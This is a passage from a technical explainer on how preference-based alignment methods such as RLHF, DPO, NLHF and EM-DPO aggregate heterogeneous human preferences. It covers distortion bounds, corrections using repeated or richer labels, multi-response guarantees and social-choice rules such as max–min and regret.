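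In the example with b = 5, the best policy has 6.5 times RLHF's average utility only because the mismatch is extreme. If π_ref gave C just once in a million times and the KL limit stayed at log 2, RLHF would use most of that allowance to make C more common, and the best policy would have only about 1.25 times RLHF's average utility.

This result considerably weakens the case against RLHF, but it doesn't make the two methods equal. A constant factor still matters when the bound is only 2 or 3. The result for matched distributions assumes that both responses are sampled independently from π_ref, so it does not cover pairs like those in the chain. It also does not automatically extend to DPO, which has no separate fitted reward to clip. In practice, it is safer to collect comparisons between responses sampled from the model about to be trained than to use a public dataset of other models' answers,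 which the result does not cover.

### How NLHF takes account of intensity

NLHF has the best guarantee for average utility, which may seem odd because it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, even if the majority prefers it only slightly. Suppose 51% of users get a utility of 0.01 from response X and nothing from response Y, while the other 49% get 1 from Y and nothing from X. If everyone always chose the response they liked more, X would win 51% of comparisons and NLHF would always give it, although Y's average utility is about 96 times as high.

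With b = 5, the first group chooses X only 51.2% of the time, while the second chooses Y 99.3% of the time. X then wins just 26% of comparisons, so NLHF selects Y. Intensity of preference affects which option wins the majority, because the choices of people with weak preferences partly cancel out. NLHF leaves out only the differences in intensity that σ flattens.

The guarantee therefore depends on annotators hesitating when they care little. If they deliberate and notice every small difference, b is higher and the guarantee is weaker, even though each label records the annotator's preference more accurately. A developer can also lose this information after collecting it. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments reduce the preference probabilities to majority labels before training, which removes the margins that the proof uses.

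### What the ratio leaves out

Distortion depends on where the utility scale starts. In the example with 100 responses, adding 0.5 to every utility would change neither the comparisons nor the absolute gap of 0.015, but it would reduce the ratio of the best response's utility to the others' from 2.53 to 1.03. We can't determine the right zero point from comparisons. The worst ratios arise when even the best response is nearly worthless to most users, which is probably unusual for a capable assistant.

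Large absolute losses are also possible. Suppose b = 5, 42% of users get a utility of 1 from X and 0 from Y, and the other 58% get 0.37 from Y and 0 from X. Y wins 50.4% of comparisons, so both NLHF and RLHF without a KL limit always choose Y. Y's average utility is 0.21, about half of X's 0.42.

A common scale for all users is also a strong assumption. An average counts one user's gain of 0.5 as equal to another's, and the model treats both users' choices as equally consistent, although careful annotators choose more consistently than careless ones.

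Even when utilities are comparable, a developer might not want to maximise their average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities, a standard measure that favours more equal outcomes, is higher for the first response.

The theory treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any form. In a real model, prompts share parameters, and the policies the model can express may not form a convex set, so the kind of equilibrium the proof uses may not exist.

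NLHF's guarantee also requires accurate preference probabilities. For a finite dataset, Gölz and colleagues subtract an error term from the guarantee. This term shrinks with the number of comparisons but grows as the rarest response becomes rarer. In the example where C makes up 99% of the sample, only one comparison in 20,000 is between A and B, yet NLHF needs that comparison to choose well. Most pairs of possible responses to a real prompt never appear in the data, and the theorem doesn't cover the preference model's mistakes on them.

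### Beyond the worst case

Losses are smaller when users largely agree. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a bound that depends on how much users would gain if each received their own favourite response instead of what the best shared policy gives them. With b = 5 and unlimited data, NLHF's average utility falls short of the best shared policy's by at most 1.53 times this gain. If the best shared policy has an average utility of 0.80 and individual favourites would give 0.85, NLHF achieves at least 0.72, so the best shared policy's average utility is at most 1.11 times NLHF's. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, NLHF does as well as the best shared policy.

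Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on actual ratings. One dataset had 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, and the researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. They treated the ratings as utilities and trained each method on one simulated comparison per respondent. The reference policy was uniform, and the KL limit was 0.5. They calculated the ratio for each of several overlapping groups, including the whole population, and recorded the highest.

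| | Coffee ratings | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, choices without error | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| NLHF, b = 4 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Uniform reference policy, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Without errors, b is infinite and the theory gives no bound, yet the best policy for the worst-served group had only about 1.3 times NLHF's average utility. These ratios are far from the worst case, but the set-up keeps them low because there were few options and the KL limit restricted the best policy as well as the trained one. The study did not include RLHF or DPO, so it doesn't show whether the theoretical gap between them and NLHF appears in practice.

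On the coffee data, NLHF raised average utility compared with the uniform policy but lowered it for several groups. Its worst-served group did worse, relative to that group's own best policy, than with no training. The theorem bounds only the population's average, and one shared policy can raise that average while making some groups worse off.

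## What can richer data or more than one answer add?

An anonymous comparison records one choice by one user, and populations with different average rewards can produce identical comparisons. Developers can ease this problem by collecting more informative data. A single shared policy also cannot satisfy everyone when users want different things, which developers can ease by offering more than one answer.

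### Two choices from the same user

When users disagree, DPO misjudges the average reward because it treats the average of σ as if it were σ of the average. Let Δ be how much more reward a user gets from y than from y', and let m be the average of Δ across users. A Taylor expansion around m gives

σ(Δ) ≈ σ(m) + σ'(m) · (Δ − m) + ½σ''(m) · (Δ − m)².

Averaging over users removes the middle term, because deviations from the average cancel. This leaves

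P(y ≻ y') ≈ σ(m) + ½σ''(m) · V,

where V is the variance of Δ across users. DPO keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues keep both, with the difference in implicit rewards in place of m, and call the method first-order corrected DPO.

The correction needs V, which a broad class of estimators provably cannot recover from anonymous comparisons, but two choices from each user are enough to estimate it. Suppose each user judges the same pair twice, independently. Let J₁ be the chance that a user picks y both times, and J₂ the chance that the user picks y first and y' second. J₁ is the average of σ(Δ)², and J₁ + J₂ is P(y ≻ y'), so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of the users' choice probabilities. Dividing this variance by σ'(m)² gives an estimate of V.

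Suppose half of the users gain 2 units from the full email draft over the short one, and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and users choose the full draft 69% of the time, from which DPO would infer a gap of 0.80. Here J₁ is 0.513 and J₂ is 0.178. With the correction, training from the reference policy arrives at a gap of 1.01.

The approximation is worse when users differ more. In the earlier example, where half of users gain 4 units and half lose 1, the correction lowers the predicted probability at the true average gap too far, from 0.82 to 0.52, when the true value is 0.63.

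A real person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the two choices can instead concern different prompts. A network learns how often both choices go a given way, and the method then applies the network to a comparison paired with itself. The estimate of V therefore depends on how well the network generalises.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small artificial world with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. DPO favoured responses in the middle of the range, while the optimal policy and corrected DPO both favoured responses towards either side. Making the correction stronger than the theory suggests brought corrected DPO even closer to the optimal policy.

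### Labels from every type of user

The correction is only approximate. An exact method exists if a representative of every user type labels each pair. Suppose there are n equally common types, each following Bradley–Terry. The odds that they all choose y rather than all choosing y' are the product of the individual odds, and so

P(all choose y | all agree) = σ(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) = σ(n · m).

The labels on which everyone agrees therefore reveal the average gap. Shirali and colleagues use this to define a loss that equals −log σ(n · [r̂(w) − r̂(l)]) when all types prefer w to l, and zero when they disagree. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss gives the optimal policy for the average reward.

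In the example with gaps of 4 and −1, both types choose the full draft 26.4% of the time and both choose the short one 1.3% of the time. The odds are e³, so the log-odds are 3, and half of that is 1.5, the correct average gap. But the method discards the other 72% of the data, where the types disagree. The discarded share grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types are all indifferent between two responses, they all agree on only one comparison in 512.

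Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types, no loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies can also use the disagreements.

The difficulty already appears with two types. In one population, both types are indifferent between A and B. In another, the first type gains 3 units from A and the second loses 3. The average gap is zero in both populations, so a consistent loss must settle at zero in both. If each disagreement pushes the policy towards the response the first type chose, the pushes cancel in the first population. In the second population, 91% of the time the first type chooses A and the second chooses B, so the policy drifts towards A. If every disagreement instead pushes the policy in the same direction, the agreements must push it back. But agreements make up half the labels in the first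 population and only 9% in the second, so no fixed push balances both.

A separate reward model for each type avoids the problem because it can learn from all of that type's labels, whatever the other types chose. A single policy trained for the average has only one implicit reward per response, which does not show how far apart the types are. A developer can average the separate rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run ordinary DPO without any reinforcement learning. This requires training and storing an extra model for every type.

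These rewards can also be implicit. If DPO trains one policy per type with the same β and π_ref, the optimal policy for the average reward is proportional to the geometric mean of those policies. The theorem rules out a shortcut that trains only the final policy.

The failures described in earlier sections come from fitting one reward to everyone's pooled choices. When the labels identify who made each choice, fitting several rewards makes better use of the data than a direct method can, which weakens the general case against rewards.

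An experiment with Llama 3 8B is consistent with this. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three artificial types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and measured how often each trained model ranked two responses in the order of their average reward. With anonymous labels, a reward model was right 89.6% of the time and DPO 67.4%. With the agreement-only loss, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Using a reward model instead of DPO therefore made a much larger difference (22.2 points) than the extra labels did (4.3 points). The experiment did not measure the effect of discarding data, because the researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until they agreed.

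### Choosing among three responses

Both methods so far need to link labels to users or types. Asking a different question may remove that need, even if each anonymous user answers only once.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that single choices between two responses cannot identify the mix of users. Suppose half the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of responses, whether their preferences are strong or weak, and they would split the same way if everyone were indifferent.

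A choice among three responses distinguishes these cases. If the first camp gives emails A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second gives them −2, 0 and 2, users shown all three pick B 12% of the time. If the rewards were half as large, they would pick B 24% of the time, and indifferent users would pick it 33% of the time.

Fox and colleagues proved the general result in econometrics in 2012, for consumer choice. If each user's reward is linear in known features, one choice per user from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited users, so a full ranking is unnecessary. The features must vary enough in every direction, tastes must be independent of which responses a user sees, and the distribution of tastes must not have extremely heavy tails. The theorem does not establish how many users a developer needs, and detecting small differences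 in choice probabilities could take a great many.

Chidambaram and colleagues' counterexample uses one comparison per user. Repeated comparisons carry more information, as the correction to DPO shows. In the example above, a user who judged A and C twice would almost always make the same choice both times, whereas an indifferent user would do so half the time. With enough varied comparisons, a developer can recover one person's linear reward exactly, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

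### Finding user types with EM-DPO

To find the types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures. EM-DPO starts with several copies of the reference policy, one per supposed type, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each type, from the type's current share and how well its policy predicts the annotator's choices.
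2. Update the shares, and retrain each policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and one annotator has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 80% and the second type's gives each 40%, the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064), or 89%. When annotators choose among three responses, the loss uses the probability that the chosen response beats both others.

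An experiment tested this on phrases from a personality questionnaire, with three artificial personalities. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each user made one choice. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked that personality's choices correctly.

| Training | First | Second (opposite of first) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
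| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Using choices among three responses helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in each choice, since picking one response from three gives the results of two comparisons.

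A second test used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 binary choices per simulated user. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO policy for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). EM can converge to a poor solution, depending on where it starts. The method also assumes a fixed number of distinct types, although real tastes probably vary continuously.

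### Ratings of preference strength

A comparison records a narrow win and a landslide in the same way. Viano and colleagues study data that also include a rating gap g, an estimate of how much better the winner is. Their rating DPO (RDPO) uses the loss

−log σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l) − t · g),

where t is the developer's trust in the ratings. This is DPO with a margin that differs from pair to pair. If the ratings match the true reward, the policy learns 1 + t times the true gaps, so the target is the RLHF policy with a KL strength of β/(1 + t). A second version, ML-RDPO, leaves the DPO loss unchanged and adds

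(g − [r̂(w) − r̂(l)])² / (2v),

where v is the variance of the noise in the ratings.

Ratings help most when one response is much better than the other. Estimating a true gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 600 comparisons, and a gap of 10 takes about 88,000, because the estimate depends on how often the better response loses, which is rare. With ratings whose noise variance is 1, four observations would be enough in either case. This is why known error bounds for methods that use only a fixed set of comparisons grow exponentially with the range of rewards, while the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially if the ratings are accurate. If the ratings are inaccurate, both new methods can still match DPO's bound, provided the developer correctly sets how much to trust the ratings.

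In experiments with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings, RDPO ranked first in three of six tests and second or third in the others. When the winner's and loser's ratings were swapped in up to 30% of the data, performance fell quickly with t = 4 but hardly changed with t = 1. ML-RDPO can also use data in which only some pairs have ratings, and it beat DPO when half the pairs had them.

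Viano and colleagues assume a single shared reward, so they do not address disagreement, but ratings could help there too. If each anonymous user reports a reward gap without bias, the average report estimates the average gap, because σ is not applied to the gaps before averaging. Ratings could therefore distinguish populations whose comparisons are identical. This requires users to share a scale, but one person may say "much better" for a gap that another would call "slightly better".

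### Offering several answers

Better data can reveal what users want, but a single answer still cannot satisfy people who want different things. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* asks what a model can guarantee if it offers k responses and the user picks a favourite. The model wins if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as the single response of a rival policy. The best possible guarantee is a win rate of

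k/(k + 1),

or 50% for one response, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

No method can guarantee more. Suppose there are very many possible responses and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Whichever k responses the model offers, a user prefers a new response to all of them with probability 1/(k + 1).

The guarantee comes from a game with k + 1 players, in which each player gives one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and no player can win more often by switching to another policy. Any other policy therefore beats k independent samples from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. With k = 1, the equilibrium policy is the Nash policy of NLHF.

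Sampling the Nash policy repeatedly does not give the same guarantee. When users split 51 to 49 between two answers, every sample is the majority's answer. The equilibrium policy for k = 2 gives the majority's answer 50.5% of the time, and two samples from it beat either rival 87.5% of the time.

The number of responses has to be chosen before training. If a policy is trained for k responses but shows only one, its guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1). For k = 3, that is 25%, compared with 50% for the Nash policy. The guarantee is also lower against a rival that offers several responses. If the rival draws ℓ independent samples from one policy, a suitably trained model can guarantee k/(k + ℓ).

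This kind of training also needs different data. Suppose half the users rank three emails A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and a model that offers A and C gives everyone their favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the favourites are now B and C. A developer therefore can't learn from pairwise comparisons which two emails to offer, but could by asking users to choose among all three.

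The paper contains no experiments with language models. It proves that a self-play algorithm converges to a suitable policy but gives no convergence rate. It also assumes that the user, or a model acting for the user, reliably picks the best response, which is plausible when comparing two short emails but much less so with nine long reports.

### Sets of calibrated rewards

Another approach keeps several rewards and trains a policy for each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of rewards pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y′, the total weight of the rewards that score y higher equals the share of annotators who prefer y. For the Condorcet cycle with two-thirds majorities, three equally weighted rewards that rank the emails A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are perfectly calibrated, whereas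 no single score can reproduce even the majority preferences.

A small set of rewards is enough for approximate calibration. If we pick k annotators at random and use their rewards, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every preference probability known.

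They therefore build the set greedily, fitting the first reward model to the observed vote shares and each later one to the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had lower squared error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six rewards.

That comparison favours the sets because it treats a single reward as predicting that all annotators agree. If 63% of annotators prefer a response, the squared error of that prediction is at least 0.37², or 0.14. But a single Bradley–Terry reward can predict 63% and have no error on that pair. The experiment shows that several rewards describe disagreement better than one fixed ranking does, but not that they predict vote shares better than an ordinary reward model.

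A calibrated set could include an extreme reward, one that disagrees with annotators far more than the best single reward does. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such rewards with a limited loss of calibration. This result is of little use when annotators often disagree with each other. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, the average majority is 63%, so even the best single reward disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. The theorem's threshold for an extreme reward is more than twice that figure, so hardly any reward would exceed it.

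Developers can use the resulting policies in three ways. They can show the user an answer from each policy, either separately or merged; choose the policy that fits the user's stated preferences; or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random selection keeps the population's variety across many conversations, but any one user may get an answer that suits someone else.

Calibration on pairs also does not ensure that the set contains everyone's favourite. If half the users rank the emails A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, then a pair of rewards that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B is perfectly calibrated. Yet neither reward puts A first, as half the users do.

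### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who must deploy one policy can aim to protect the group that the policy serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward for each group and trains the policy to maximise the lowest group's expected reward, minus the usual KL penalty. It takes this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. According to *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining separately trained policies, this approach is resource-intensive because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning, and competing objectives can make training unstable.

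*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses no reward model. It adds each annotator's group to the prompt and minimises the DPO loss of the group for which that loss is highest. The same approach works with IPO. In the paper's experiments, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences in loss between groups.

However, a policy can have a high loss on a group without serving it badly. If one group's choices split 60–40 and another's split 95–5, even a model that predicts both splits exactly has a loss of 0.67 on the first group and 0.20 on the second. Training would then concentrate on the first group because its members' choices are less predictable.

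### Is the average the only sound target?

Shirali and colleagues object to max–min on principle. Their theorem on combining rewards allows only weighted averages (affine functions), because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to one type's rewards. The choice matters in the earlier example of summary lengths, where the first type gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0.

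| Rule, without a KL penalty | Resulting policy | Expected rewards of the three types |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average reward | Any mixture of short and long | Average of 1.33 |
| Maximise the lowest reward | Always medium | 1, 1, 1 |
| The same, after adding 4 to the third type's rewards | Half short, half long | 2, 2, 4 |
| Minimise the highest regret | Half short, half long | 2, 2, 0 |

Adding 4 to the third type's rewards changes none of its choices but completely changes the max–min policy. Before the change, the third type appears worst off and decides the outcome, and afterwards it has no influence.

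A defender of max–min can reply that the constants are no longer arbitrary if information beyond the comparisons shows how well off each group is. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) in effect fixes the constants by assuming that every party gives the same reward, C₀, to a response whose features are all zero. The data identify which party made each comparison. Changing C₀ for everyone at once cannot affect the max–min choice, though it can affect a rule that multiplies the parties' rewards. But choosing a different zero point for the features would shift each party's rewards by a different amount, so the assumption can still affect the max–min choice.

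Zhong and colleagues also give an example in which three responses, A, B and C, have the same average reward. One party gives them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other gives them 0, ½ and 1. Max–min picks B as the compromise, but only because they restrict the choice to policies that always give the same response. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time also gives each party ½ on average, so it would tie with B.

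Another reply is to measure regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do. A group's regret is the expected reward it would get from its own best policy minus the expected reward it gets from the shared policy. Adding a constant to the group's rewards changes both terms equally, so regret stays the same. The theorem covers only rules that score a response using users' rewards for that response alone. It doesn't apply to this rule because regret also depends on the group's rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score falls outside their theorem for the same reason.

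Under this rule, the choice between two responses can depend on a third that isn't picked. Suppose two users give response X rewards of 3 and 1, and give Y rewards of 2 and 2. The highest regret is 1 for both responses. If a third response with rewards of 0 and 4 becomes available, X's highest regret rises to 3 and Y's to 2, so the rule picks Y. If the third response has rewards of 6 and −5 instead, X's highest regret is 3 and Y's is 4, so the rule picks X. A language model can produce endless alternatives, so regret depends on how well the developer knows each group's best policy.

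Chidambaram and colleagues estimate regret from the implicit rewards of the EM-DPO policies. Their practical algorithm repeatedly retrains one policy with DPO, giving more weight to groups with high regret. On the survey data, the highest regret of any inferred group was 1.73 with this algorithm, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the EM-DPO policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These results measure regret against the rewards that EM-DPO inferred, so they would not show the regret of a group it failed to find.

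The two sides are closer than the theorem suggests because, in theory, a policy that minimises the highest regret also maximises some weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights that depend on the problem. In the summary example, the weights are one half for each of the first two types and zero for the third. The third type gets nothing it wants because its regret is only 1, while the other two types each have a regret of 2. A policy that protects the groups with the most to lose can therefore ignore a group with less at stake.

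The theorem also does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because any others would need a strong justification, but they accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Even equal weights are not neutral, because users with sharper choices count for more in the average.
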